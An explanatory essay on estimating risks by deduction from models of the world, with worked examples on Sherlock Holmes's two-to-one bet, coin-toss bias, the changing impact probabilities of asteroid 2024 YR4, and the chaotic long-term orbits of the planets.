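# When risk can be deduced from a model of the world, and why this fails for long-range forecasts

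## What it means to deduce a risk from a model

Risk assessment means estimating how likely a harmful event is and how much harm it would do. For common harms, such as car crashes, analysts count past cases. But some of the events that governments worry about most have happened rarely or never, so there are few or no cases to count. For several of these, people have instead calculated a probability from a description of the process that would cause the event, such as the orbit of an asteroid or the workings of a reactor's pumps and valves. Such a description is a world model, an explicit account of the states a system can be in and how one state leads to the next. With a world model, analysts can estimate the probability of a disaster before one has ever happened. The estimate depends on the model's accuracy, though, and a model that works well over a week may be useless over a century.

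### Three ways to arrive at a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distinguish three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. They criticise forecasts of existential risk from AI, but the distinction applies to any risk.

An inductive estimate takes its probability from how often similar events have happened. A car insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among drivers in the same city, then perhaps narrows the set by age or type of car. The past cases it treats as similar enough are the reference class. There is never one correct reference class, and the analyst has to choose by intuition. The choice matters little for car accidents, where Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different dataset might shift the estimate by about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. It matters more for a question such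 as whether Greece would leave the euro in 2015. Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher they quote, saw at least three candidate classes for that question: failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. These three classes may not have similar frequencies.

A deductive estimate is calculated from a model of the process, whether or not the event has ever occurred. Anyone who accepts the model and its inputs has to accept the number, so someone who doubts the number can look for the assumption they disagree with.

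A subjective estimate states a person's judgement, with no calculation that others can repeat. Narayanan and Kapoor mention odds on the Kentucky Derby, which a tipster need not justify because the listener is free to ignore them. Such a number is usually backed by the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think a subjective estimate still needs an inductive or deductive basis, and merely spares the forecaster from explaining it. That seems a little harsh. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out that someone who treats probability as a degree of belief still has to give reasons, which others can challenge. They also note that expert opinion has a good record in many sciences.

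Beard and colleagues also classify the methods more finely. They reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard and found ten methods, which they group into four families: abstract arguments that use no evidence about any specific hazard, models, the opinions of individuals or surveyed groups, and structured exercises in which experts deliberate or trade on their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's threefold scheme would treat counting past volcanic eruptions to get a yearly rate as induction, but Beard and colleagues classify it as modeling, because whoever does the counting assumes an underlying regularity in the eruptions.

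### Sherlock Holmes's two-to-one bet

Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate deduction with a bet that Sherlock Holmes makes in Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*. The Standard Ebooks text contains everything needed to check his arithmetic.

In a Sherlock Holmes story, a thief named Beppo, chased by the police, hides a stolen pearl in the wet plaster of a bust of Napoleon, one of six drying at the works where he has a job. The works sells all six while he spends a year in prison. After his release, somebody starts smashing busts across London. The list below shows what has happened to each of the six by the evening when Holmes tells Inspector Lestrade that the betting is "exactly two to one" on catching the man at Chiswick that night.

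| Where the bust went | Condition that evening | Could the pearl be in it? |
|---|---|---|
| Morse Hudson's shop | In pieces | No, since the thief went on searching |
| Dr Barnicot's house | In pieces | No, for the same reason |
| Dr Barnicot's surgery | In pieces | No, for the same reason |
| Horace Harker, Kensington | In pieces since early that morning | Yes |
| Josiah Brown, Chiswick | Whole | Yes |
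| Mr Sandeford, Reading | Whole | Yes |

The pearl could have been in any of three busts, the two that are still whole or Harker's, because Holmes could not rule out that Beppo had already found it in Harker's. If all three are equally likely, there is a one in three chance that the hunt is over, so the odds are two to one that it goes on.

That gives the chance that Beppo is still searching. The chance that he turns up at Chiswick that same night is a different quantity, and to get it Holmes has to multiply:

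P(Beppo comes to Chiswick tonight) = 2/3 × h × c

Here h is the probability that Beppo, if still searching, strikes again that night, and c is the probability that he then tries Chiswick before Reading. Holmes sets both to 1. He explains only afterwards that a man who has just committed a murder would "probably hurry" and would obviously go for the London bust first. Both are guesses about character. With h at 0.8 and c at 0.75, which are also plausible, the answer falls from 0.67 to 0.40, and Holmes should have bet the other way. Less obviously, Holmes also assumes that Beppo knows the last two addresses, is looking for a single object, and will stop once he has it. He had some evidence that Beppo was searching for something, because Beppo had carried Harker's bust past one empty house to break it at another, under a street lamp.

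Beppo comes, which rules out Harker's bust and leaves the pearl equally likely to be at Chiswick or at Reading. The Chiswick fragments contain nothing, so the probability for Reading goes to 1. Holmes buys that bust, breaks it and finds the pearl. Given that the pearl was in one of the six busts, the conclusion that it was in the Reading one is certain. The two-thirds chance that Beppo would come is less secure, and his coming once is poor evidence that those odds were right.

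Writers use "inductive" and "deductive" in different ways. Holmes calls his own method "inductive reasoning", while *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), an American manual for reactor engineers, calls deductive analysis "Sherlock Holmesian". In the handbook's terms, engineers doing an inductive analysis start from a broken part and work out what will happen to the system. In a deductive analysis, they start from a failed system and work back to the causes. Both are deductive in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense whenever the probability comes from a model of how the system works.

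### The general form

Every deductive estimate has the same skeleton. Let x stand for one complete set of inputs, meaning the starting state of the system together with any constants the model needs. Let p(x) be the probability of that set. Let h(x) equal 1 if the model, started from x, ends in the event E, and 0 if it does not. Then

P(E) = Σ p(x) · h(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. In words, the probability of the event is the share of possible inputs, weighted by how likely each is, that the model carries to the event. If the inputs vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. If the model's own rules involve chance, the random draws count as part of x.

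The chance of rolling a total of ten or more with two fair dice can be deduced from a model. The inputs are the 36 possible pairs of faces, each with probability 1/36, and the model adds the two faces in each pair. Six pairs total ten or more (4 and 6, 6 and 4, 5 and 5, 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6), so the chance is 6/36, or 1/6. Someone who had never seen dice thrown could work this out.

When a model has more than a handful of inputs, nobody can go through all the combinations, so modelers usually use Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times with inputs drawn at random and count how often the event occurs. Eckhardt (1987), in *The Monte Carlo Method*, traces the idea to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who in 1946 wanted to know the chance of winning a game of Canfield solitaire. After spending much time on the combinatorics, he wondered whether it would be more practical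 to lay the cards out a hundred times and count the wins.

His colleague John von Neumann saw a use for this in weapons design. In a March 1947 letter, he described how a computer could follow single neutrons through the material of a fission bomb. Each neutron's history corresponds to one game of solitaire. Random numbers determine how far the neutron flies before it hits a nucleus, and whether the collision scatters it, absorbs it or splits the nucleus and releases more neutrons. The odds at each step come from the measured properties of the material. Von Neumann thought that following 100 neutrons through 100 collisions each would take about five hours on the ENIAC, an early electronic computer. *Hitting the Jackpot* (Summerscales, 2023) credits Robert Richtmyer and Nick Metropolis alongside von Neumann with developing the method, which has since spread to many other fields.

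The error from random sampling shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. For the two dice, a hundred simulated throws give an answer that is typically off by about four percentage points, and ten thousand throws reduce this to about 0.4. Rare events are harder to estimate. If the true probability is one in a million, a million runs produce one case on average and have more than a one-in-three chance of producing none. Eckhardt describes a way around this for radiation shields, which only one neutron in many thousands gets through. The program adds up the small probability of escape at every step instead of waiting for an actual escape.

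### Wrong inputs and wrong models

If one of the two dice is loaded so that it lands on six a quarter of the time, and its other five faces are equally likely, the chance of ten or more rises from 0.167 to 0.20. Not knowing about the loading is an example of input uncertainty, which means not knowing exactly the starting state or the constants that go into a model. We can fix this by measurement. If we throw the suspect die a few thousand times and correct p(x), the same formula gives the right answer.

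Suppose instead that both dice are fair but a hidden magnet makes the second always copy the first. Only a double five or a double six now reaches ten, so the chance is 2/6, twice the original figure. Measuring each die separately will never reveal this, since each still shows every face one time in six. The model is wrong because it treats the dice as independent. This kind of fault, a missing cause or a wrong equation, is called structural error, and better measurements of the inputs do not remove it. More computing does not remove it either, since ten million simulated throws of independent dice will only give a very precise estimate of the original 0.167.

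Uncertain inputs alone can ruin a risk estimate. Beard and colleagues report two estimates of the chance that research on altered influenza viruses starts a pandemic, one by Lipsitch and Inglesby and one by Fouchier. Both multiply the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that it then escapes the laboratory, but their results differ by more than seven orders of magnitude. Because the two estimates use the same model, a reader can see that the disagreement is about the inputs.

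Structural error does not show up in the result this way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on reactor risk assessment divides uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty is the same as input uncertainty. Model uncertainty and completeness uncertainty both concern structural error, the first where the model has the relations wrong and the second where it leaves something out.

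Omitting a cause of failure distorts a calculated risk most when that risk is very small. In an example from Vesely and colleagues' handbook, an analyst studies only faults with a probability of about one in 1,000 and ignores those nearer to one in 10,000. The designers then duplicate each part, so that both copies must fail for the system to fail, and the calculated risk drops to one in a million. The ignored events still occur at one in 10,000, so the system is a hundred times less safe than the calculation implies. In a simpler example, a machine's hardware fails with a probability of one in a million per month, but its operators shut it down every month for a five-minute check. The check makes the machine unavailable about a hundred times more than hardware failure does. When an analysis produces a figure such as 10⁻¹⁶, the handbook advises concluding that the system will fail in some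 way nobody considered.

An analyst can add an allowance for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model has made many predictions, the analyst can estimate that chance from how often they were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the allowance has to be a guess, because no model can be used to estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. They are right when the model makes only one prediction, about an unprecedented event.

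### A deduction tested on 350,757 coins

The coin toss shows how much observation goes into a good deduction. In 2007 the mathematician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues published a physical model of a coin flipped with the thumb. When a person flips a coin, its axis of rotation wobbles. In the model, this wobble makes the coin spend slightly more of its flight with the starting side up, so it lands that way slightly more often. The size of this bias depends on the size of the wobble, which no theory supplies. The three measured the wobble using high-speed video and tosses of coins with ribbons attached, and estimated a chance of about 51% that a coin lands with the same side up as it started.

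Earlier records of coin tosses could not show whether coins tend to land on the side they started on. The statistician Karl Pearson had tossed a coin 24,000 times and the mathematician John Kerrich 10,000 times, but nobody had noted which side was up at the start. In *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) had 48 people toss 44 kinds of coin 350,757 times on video. The coins landed on the starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. Heads and tails came up about equally often.

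This is about as good as the method gets, but 51% is only an average across throwers. Individual throwers ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the bias faded as people got more practice. A forecast for one particular thrower would require knowing how much that person makes the coin wobble.

Most real estimates mix deduction with induction, because people learn both the laws and the inputs from observation. The odds in von Neumann's neutron calculations came from experiments, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe the estimate for asteroid impacts as a combination of the two. Unlike an inductive estimate, a deductive one doesn't need past cases of the event itself, only observations of the parts and of the laws that connect them.

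### Five questions to put to a deduced risk

Since the weak points are always in the same places, the same questions apply to an orbit, a reactor or an economy.

1. Does anyone know the laws that drive the process, and has anyone tested them on fresh data? Fresh data are data that the modellers did not use to build the model. With enough adjustable constants a model can be made to fit almost any past, so a good fit to old data proves little. The coin model passed this test.

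2. Is the list of causes complete? Completeness is the condition that every important way the event could come about is in the model. Vesely and colleagues think it impossible to identify every hazard in a system of any complexity, so in practice the question is how much the omissions could add.

3. Can anyone measure the inputs? Diaconis and his colleagues could film a wobble. The probability that an infected laboratory worker starts a pandemic is much harder to observe, hence the seven orders of magnitude.

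4. Does the required date fall within the horizon? The horizon is how far ahead a model's answers are still informative. In some systems small errors grow at a steady rate, and then even perfect laws run out. An error of one millimetre that doubles at every step passes a kilometre after twenty steps, and starting with an error a thousand times smaller buys only ten steps more.

5. Does the system keep its rules when people learn and react? Planets do not read forecasts. People do, and Beard and colleagues note that taking a threat more seriously may lead to greater efforts against it, which changes the risk under assessment. They generally assume that people go on reducing risks about as much as they did when the assessment was made. A harder case is an open-ended system, one that can produce new kinds of things, actions or causes that nobody could list in advance. Holmes understood the problem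 on a small scale. On the day of his bet he let a newspaper print that the bust-breaker was a lunatic, so that Beppo would think himself safe and carry on as before. Had the paper reported that detectives would be waiting in Chiswick, the pearl would have been just as likely to be in each of the three busts, and the odds of catching him there would have collapsed.

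## An asteroid on a known orbit: 2024 YR4

Asteroid impacts are about the easiest risk to deduce. Asteroids move under gravity, whose laws astronomers have tested for centuries, and they do not react to forecasts. The main uncertainty is exactly where an asteroid is and how fast it is moving. In early 2025 this uncertainty led astronomers to estimate a 3.1% chance that a newly found asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. Six days later their estimate was almost zero, although the asteroid had not changed course.

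2024 YR4 is about 60 metres across. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, compares it with the object that exploded over Tunguska in Siberia in 1908. An asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013, damaging more than 7,200 buildings and injuring more than 1,500 people.

### From telescope positions to a probability

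Three systems calculate impact probabilities for newly found asteroids: NASA's Sentry, the European Space Agency's Aegis, and NEODyS in Italy. Their methods differ in detail, but the basic procedure has four steps.

The first step is to fit an orbit to the telescope positions. Six numbers fix an orbit, three for the asteroid's position at some moment and three for its velocity. A photograph supplies only a direction, which astronomers measure against the background stars, so they have to infer the distance. A program tries out orbits, works out where each telescope should have found the asteroid, and keeps the orbit that makes this sum smallest:

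S = Σ ((measured direction − predicted direction) / uncertainty)²

The sum includes every measurement, and dividing by the uncertainty gives the more precise ones more influence. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncertainty of the discovery measurements at 0.2 arcseconds or better. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.

Many other orbits fit the measurements almost as well, and the second step is to describe their range. The fit gives an uncertainty for each of the six numbers and shows how their errors are correlated. For example, an orbit that starts slightly farther away may have to be slightly faster. A computer can then draw orbits at random from this range, with better-fitting orbits more likely to be chosen. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) uses 10,000 such orbits.

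Third, the program carries each candidate orbit forward to 2032, recalculating the pull of the Sun, the planets and the Moon as it goes. 2024 YR4 orbits the Sun every four years, so it returns to the Earth's neighbourhood in 2028 and 2032. Candidates with slightly different periods drift apart, and by 2032 they form a long thin line, with the early arrivals at one end and the late ones at the other. Timing matters because the Earth moves its own diameter along its orbit in about seven minutes.

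The last step is to count the candidates that hit the Earth. Astronomers use the B-plane, a plane through the centre of the Earth at right angles to the asteroid's direction of approach. They mark where each candidate would cross this plane if the Earth's gravity did not bend its path. Because gravity does pull the asteroid in, the target is a circle larger than the Earth. Borzych gives an approach speed of 13 km/s and an impact speed of 17 km/s, so the circle's radius is the Earth's radius of 6,371 km multiplied by 17/13, or about 8,330 km. The impact probability is the share of candidates that cross inside the circle. This is the general form from the previous section, with x standing for an orbit.

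Counting hits is unreliable for rare events. At a probability of 0.004%, only 0.4 of 10,000 candidate orbits would hit Earth on average. Sentry therefore uses a method that gets accurate probabilities with less computing than a plain Monte Carlo simulation.

### Two months of changing numbers

A survey telescope in Chile found 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid passed the Earth at about twice the distance of the Moon. Within days, all three systems had calculated a small chance of an impact in 2032. Sentry's figures then changed as follows, according to Borzych, NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, and the *Final Notification* (2025) of the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), through which observatories and space agencies coordinate.

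| Date | Probability of hitting the Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| Soon after 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000 |

The timing was partly due to the full Moon, which made the sky too bright to observe such a faint object from 9 to 15 February. The 3.1% figure came from just two new positions measured after observations resumed. Observations with the largest ground-based telescopes then excluded nearly all the impact orbits within days.

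At first the impact probabilities from the three systems agreed to within 20%, but the small difference affected the official warning level. The results from ESA's Aegis and from NEODyS were just high enough for level 1 on the Torino scale, which combines the probability of an impact with its likely damage, while NASA's Sentry stayed at level 0. The probabilities then diverged. Around 21 January, Sentry gave 0.5%, Aegis 0.99% and NEODyS 0.89%. At the peak in February, the figures were 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

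Each team of analysts decided for itself which measurements to reject and which to give less weight. About a fifth of the data arrived in an old format with no room for a stated uncertainty, and some observatories had measured positions against outdated star catalogues. When the teams met in January to compare results, they discussed the weights, the rejected measurements and errors in timing (Farnocchia 2025, *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*). They decided that small differences were fine, but that all three teams' estimates of the impact probability should cross 1% at the same time.

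So the three results were not fully independent. They also shared the telescope data and the law of gravity. Their agreement is good evidence against a programming mistake, but comparing them would not have revealed a force that all three had left out. Still, a factor of two is far smaller than the gap between the two influenza estimates in the previous section.

Because the estimated chance of impact had passed 1%, IAWN sent the United Nations its first warning outside an exercise. The space agencies' planning group, which considers missions to deflect asteroids, also met in response on 5 February and decided that it was too early to recommend one. This was sensible, since the asteroid would remain visible until April and a few more weeks of measurements were likely to settle whether it would hit. If they hadn't, the next chance to observe it from the ground would have come in 2028. *2024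 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in old survey images, describes that as too late to prepare a deflection.

### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

Better data first made an impact look more likely, which many people found odd. Suppose measurements show that the asteroid will cross somewhere on a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth's target circle is about 16,700 km across and lies somewhere on the line, so the probability of a hit is 16,700/1,000,000, or 1.7%. If new measurements cut the line to 500,000 km and the Earth is still on it, the probability doubles to 3.3%. When the line shrinks again and the Earth is no longer on it, the probability drops to zero.

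A real range of orbits has no sharp ends. The best-fitting orbit is the most likely, and the probability falls off on both sides roughly as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let d be the distance from the Earth at which the best-fitting orbit crosses the plane, σ the uncertainty (one standard deviation), and W the width of the target. Then, as long as W is small compared with σ,

P ≈ (W/σ) × φ(d/σ)

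where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The table takes W as 16,700 km and d as 280,000 km, which is roughly where astronomers now expect 2024 YR4 to cross.

| Uncertainty σ | Probability of a hit |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 km | 0.33% |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.64% |
| 500,000 km | 1.1% |
| 280,000 km | 1.4% |
| 140,000 km | 0.64% |
| 70,000 km | 0.003% |

The probability of impact is highest when the uncertainty equals the miss distance, and it falls very fast as the uncertainty shrinks further. Halving the uncertainty from 140,000 to 70,000 km cuts the probability by a factor of about 200. The actual peak was higher than 1.4% because the best-fitting orbit also moved as new measurements came in. By the same formula, the probability could only have been 3.1% on 18 February if the best-fitting orbit at that date passed within about 130,000 km of the Earth's centre.

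ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall as a well understood pattern. Asteroids that make the news do follow it, but most impact probabilities never climb like this. If 10,000 asteroids each have a correctly calculated 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth, about five will hit, and those must pass 3.1% on their way to 100%. If 3.1% is also correct whenever it comes up, only about one in 32 of the asteroids that reach it will hit. So at most about 160 of the 10,000, or 1.6%, ever reach it, and nearly all of those miss. Farnocchia reasons similarly that because an object of this size hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years, one with a 1% chance of hitting should turn up about once in 50 years.

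Analysts can also simulate how the probability will change. They assume one of the candidate orbits is the true one, simulate the measurements telescopes would make, and run the calculation again. In mid-January, Farnocchia used such simulations to estimate a 70% chance that the probability would rise above 1%. That seems a little high, because the probability had only reached 0.55% by 21 January, and by the reasoning above, a correct probability of 0.55% has at most a 55% chance of reaching 1%. On 4 February, he expected the probability to end up below 0.1%, with a worst case above 20%. Paul Chodas of NASA later told Michigan Public (2025) that the pattern was expected, and that the probability would have kept rising if the asteroid had been on course to hit.

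### A chance of hitting the Moon

The orbits still possible after February 2025 missed the Earth, but some went through the Moon. As the range of orbits shrank, the probability of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to 1%, 1.7%, 3.8% and finally 4.3%, for the same reason as before. By then the asteroid was too faint for any telescope on the ground to see.

De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues photographed the asteroid with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026. Their paper, *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026), gives enough figures for a reader to redo the calculation. The candidate orbits lie almost along a line, so one coordinate on the B-plane is enough to tell whether an orbit hits the Moon. They call this coordinate ζ (zeta) and measure it in kilometres from the Earth. An orbit hits the Moon if ζ lies between −260,500 and −257,870 km.

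The old orbit gave ζ = −269,000 ± 23,000 km. To find the probability, we express the two edges of the Moon's interval in standard deviations from the best estimate:

(−260,500 + 269,000) / 23,000 = 0.370

(−257,870 + 269,000) / 23,000 = 0.484

A normal distribution has 64.4% of its probability below the first value and 68.6% below the second. That leaves 4.2% between them, close to the published 4.3%.

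With the new images, ζ became −280,610 ± 720 km. The uncertainty is 32 times smaller than before, and the near edge of the Moon's interval is now 20,110 km away, or about 28 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a lunar impact would be a decimal point followed by about 170 zeros. This number is no more believable than the 10⁻¹⁶ in the reactor engineers' handbook, because a mistake in measuring the images is surely more likely. To guard against such a mistake, De Wit and colleagues had three groups measure the images separately, with different methods. The measured positions agreed to within about 0.05 arcseconds.

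The new position also tested the old forecast. The best estimate moved by about 11,600 km, half of the old standard deviation, so the asteroid was well inside the predicted range. The 4.3% was therefore a reasonable estimate from poorer data, and the better data pointed to the likelier outcome, a miss. NASA (2026) withdrew the figure on 5 March 2026 and explained that its knowledge of the path had improved, while the path itself had not changed. It now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface.

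Some news coverage missed this update. The headline of bdnews24.com's *Earth is in the clear* (2026), dated 28 September, says the asteroid could still hit the Moon. Origo's *Mi történne a Földön, ha egy kisbolygó eltalálná a Holdat?* (2026), from a Hungarian news site, mentions the new Webb observations but presents them as only lowering the chance, and tells readers to wait for 2028. An undated story, OKDIARIO's *El nuevo objetivo del asteroide YR4 que preocupa a la ciencia*, gives a probability between 3.8% and 4.3%. A calculated probability should always come with a date, because it depends on the data available when it was calculated.

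### What the calculation leaves out

Gravity largely determines an asteroid's path, but sunlight also has a slight effect. It warms the asteroid's surface, and because the asteroid spins, the warm side has turned a little by the time it gives off the heat. The escaping heat pushes the asteroid very weakly, which is called the Yarkovsky effect. Leaving this effect out of a model is a structural error, but a harmless one if analysts can show that the effect is small. De Wit and colleagues saw no sign of it in the measurements of 2024 YR4. They worked out how strong it could plausibly be for an object 60 metres across, and found that it adds only 5% to the uncertainty for 2032. The direct pressure of sunlight matters even less.

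The push matters more over longer periods because a steady push along the orbit shifts the asteroid by an amount that grows with the square of the time. The shift over a century would be about 200 times larger than over seven years.

Close passes are a bigger problem. When an asteroid flies by the Earth, our gravity changes its orbit, and the size of the change depends on how close it came. Two candidate orbits that differ slightly before the pass can come out of it with different periods. If the periods differ by two minutes, the asteroid's arrival times will be eight minutes apart after four more orbits, which is longer than the Earth takes to move its own diameter. Each further close pass multiplies the error again. Until 2026, some of the candidate orbits for 2024 YR4 passed the Earth in 2032 in such a way that they came back and hit it in 2047. The new data excluded these as well, along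 with every other impact in the next 100 years. The all-clear stops there, because 100 years is as far as the monitoring looks. (On vastly longer timescales the orbits of the planets are chaotic too.)

Sometimes the model is fine but astronomers cannot get the measurements in time. De Wit and colleagues consider an imaginary asteroid on the same orbit as 2024 YR4 but only about 10 metres across. Telescopes on the ground would have lost it at the beginning of February 2025, when its impact probability was above 1%, and it would have stayed on the risk list at that level only because nobody could see it any more. Webb could have followed it into March and ruled out an impact, but it cannot do this for every small asteroid that the new survey telescopes are about to find. Radar would also have helped, because it measures distance directly. Lance Benner, a radar astronomer whom Borzych interviewed,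 thinks that the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact by 2024 YR4 early on.

Astronomers can refine an asteroid's orbit with old images instead of waiting for new ones. In December 2004, the asteroid Apophis, which is more than 300 metres across, reached a 2.7% probability of hitting the Earth in 2029. The alarm lasted only a few days, because astronomers found Apophis in images taken three months before its discovery, and the longer record ruled out the impact. For 2024 YR4, several teams searched archives back to 2016 during the alert and found nothing they could trust from earlier years. They were right to be strict, because if they had accepted a faint smudge that was really something else, the calculation would have given a precise but wrong answer.

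The largest omission is undiscovered asteroids, because impact monitoring covers only objects in the catalogue. 2024 YR4 was not in the catalogue when it flew past Earth on Christmas Day, so if it had been on course to hit that day, we would have had no warning. Asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun are especially hard to find, and ESA's *Will asteroid 2024 YR4 hit the Moon* describes a planned space telescope, NEOMIR, that would look for them. The calculation can therefore be close to complete for one asteroid and still leave out most of the chance that an asteroid of this size hits Earth.

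### How well the method has been tested

A few impacts have tested such predictions. Since 2008, astronomers have spotted about a dozen small asteroids shortly before they hit the atmosphere, most only a few metres across. The first was 2008 TC3, which fell over Sudan. *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (2024) cites studies of two others, 2014 AA and 2022 EB5. In several of these cases, astronomers correctly calculated the time and place of the fall in advance. But this was the easiest version of the problem, because the object was only a few hours away and made no close pass before impact.

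Middling probabilities are much harder to check. Only two asteroids in the past 25 years, 2024 YR4 and Apophis, have reached level 3 or higher on the Torino scale. If their peak impact probabilities of 3.1% and 2.7% were correct, there was a 94% chance that both would miss. Both have missed or will miss, but this would also have been likely if the true probabilities had been half or twice as large. Two or three asteroids a year reach level 1 and soon drop back. One of these, 2025 FA22, began with an impact probability of 1 in 8,300, so testing that figure by counting impacts would take thousands of such cases.

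Besides impacts, the model predicts where the asteroid will be in the sky on any given night, and each new measurement can prove it wrong. Observatories published more than 500 observations of 2024 YR4 in its first months. The prediction for February 2026 was the hardest test, since nobody had seen the asteroid for nine months and the images showed objects far fainter than any telescope on the ground can detect. Nobody can directly check an impact probability such as 3.1%. The main reason to trust it is that it comes from the same model as hundreds of predictions that people have checked.

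### Extinction-sized impacts

Researchers can't calculate the chance that some asteroid will one day cause human extinction from an orbit, because the question isn't about a particular asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, explain how researchers estimate it instead. Researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how often each size occurs. They extend this relation between size and frequency to sizes nobody has seen hit the Earth, and then estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

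The first part of this is inductive and uses small impacts as the reference class for large ones. The physics helps, since large and small asteroids travel through the same space under the same gravity, but it does not determine how many of each there are. A rough calculation shows how much those numbers matter. De Wit and colleagues estimate that 10-metre objects hit the Earth about once a decade, and Farnocchia estimates that objects like 2024 YR4 hit once every 5,000 years. If the frequency falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles, these two estimates imply that an asteroid 10 km across hits once in about 250 billion years. But an asteroid of roughly that size hit 66 million years ago and helped to kill off the dinosaurs. If objects like 2024 YR4 hit every 2,000 years instead, the interval for a 10 km asteroid drops to about 7 billion years, so changing one input by a factor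 of 2.5 changes the result by a factor of more than 30.

Researchers do much better than this, because they have data for many sizes in between and don't have to assume the factor is constant. The estimate of how large an impact would have to be is less certain. It depends on how dust and soot would affect the climate and food supplies, and on how people would cope, rather than on orbits.

Telescope surveys can gradually replace the inductive part with a deductive one. Large asteroids are the easiest to find because they are bright, and astronomers calculate an orbit and an impact probability for each one they find. If that probability is zero for the next century, the asteroid no longer contributes to the risk over that period. The statistical estimate is then needed only for undiscovered asteroids and for comets that arrive from the outer solar system with little warning.

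## The planets' orbits over five billion years

The all-clear for 2024 YR4 covers one century. The Sun has about five billion years left before it swells into a red giant. Nobody can calculate where the inner planets will be for most of that time, but astronomers can calculate the chance that one of them is lost. Without the influence of other stars, Mercury would have about a 1% chance of hitting Venus or falling into the Sun. Passing stars, which most earlier calculations left out, add roughly half a percentage point.

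### How fast an error grows

The planets pull on one another, and Newton wondered whether those pulls could eventually wreck the system. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, recounts how Lagrange and Laplace seemed to settle the question in the 18th century by calculating that the orbits stretch and tilt too little for planets to meet. But they had kept only the simplest terms of the equations. In 1841 Urbain Le Verrier worked out some of the terms they had dropped and found that these make a real difference over long periods, so the first deduced answer, a risk of zero, contained a structural error.

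Laskar himself found in 1989 that the motion of the inner planets is chaotic, which means that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The computers of the time could not follow the planets themselves for long enough. He therefore averaged over their revolutions and followed only the slow changes in the shape and tilt of their orbits, in steps of 500 years. An error in a planet's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years:

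error after t million years = starting error × 10^(t/10)

An initial error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the initial position a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only 30 million years. A single calculated path is therefore useful for only around the first 2% of the five billion years.

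### Counting the paths that end in disaster

A thrown die has the same problem on a smaller scale. Nobody can calculate how one throw will land, but the chance of a six is still one in six. For the planets, astronomers run many simulations from slightly different starting positions, all compatible with the measurements, and count how many end badly. By Laskar's rule, a difference of 2 cm grows to 150 million km in about 130 million years, and after that the simulations have little in common except the laws they follow. Laskar found that over periods longer than 500 million years, the shapes of the inner orbits wander much like a random walk. The share of simulations that end badly therefore depends very little on the exact starting positions, and more precise measurements would not change it much.

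Mercury has the least stable orbit of the planets. An orbit's eccentricity measures how stretched it is, from 0 for a circle to almost 1 for a very long ellipse. Mercury's average distance from the Sun is 0.387 astronomical units (1 au is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), and its greatest distance is 0.387 × (1 + eccentricity). That is 0.47 au at today's eccentricity of about 0.2, but at an eccentricity of 0.85 it would be 0.72 au, which is where Venus orbits.

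Jupiter's gravity can stretch Mercury's orbit. The long axis of each planet's orbit slowly turns, Mercury's by 5.58 arcseconds a year and Jupiter's by 4.25. If chaotic drift brings the two rates together, Jupiter's pulls keep adding up and Mercury's orbit becomes more and more eccentric.

In 1994 Laskar showed that a collision was possible by searching for a path that led to one. He ran his averaged model for 500 million years, tried a few 15-metre changes in position, kept the version in which Mercury's orbit became most eccentric, and repeated this. After 13 steps Mercury could hit Venus. Because he had selected this path, it couldn't be used to estimate how likely a collision is. He needed a large number of unselected paths for that.

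In 2009, Laskar and his colleague Gastineau published a set of 2,501 simulations that used the full equations. The simulations took about six months on a new French supercomputer, with one running on each processor core. Mercury's orbit became extremely eccentric in about 1% of them. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts 16 collisions in this set: nine between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun. That is 0.64% of the simulations, with a 98% confidence interval from 0.36% to 1.13%.

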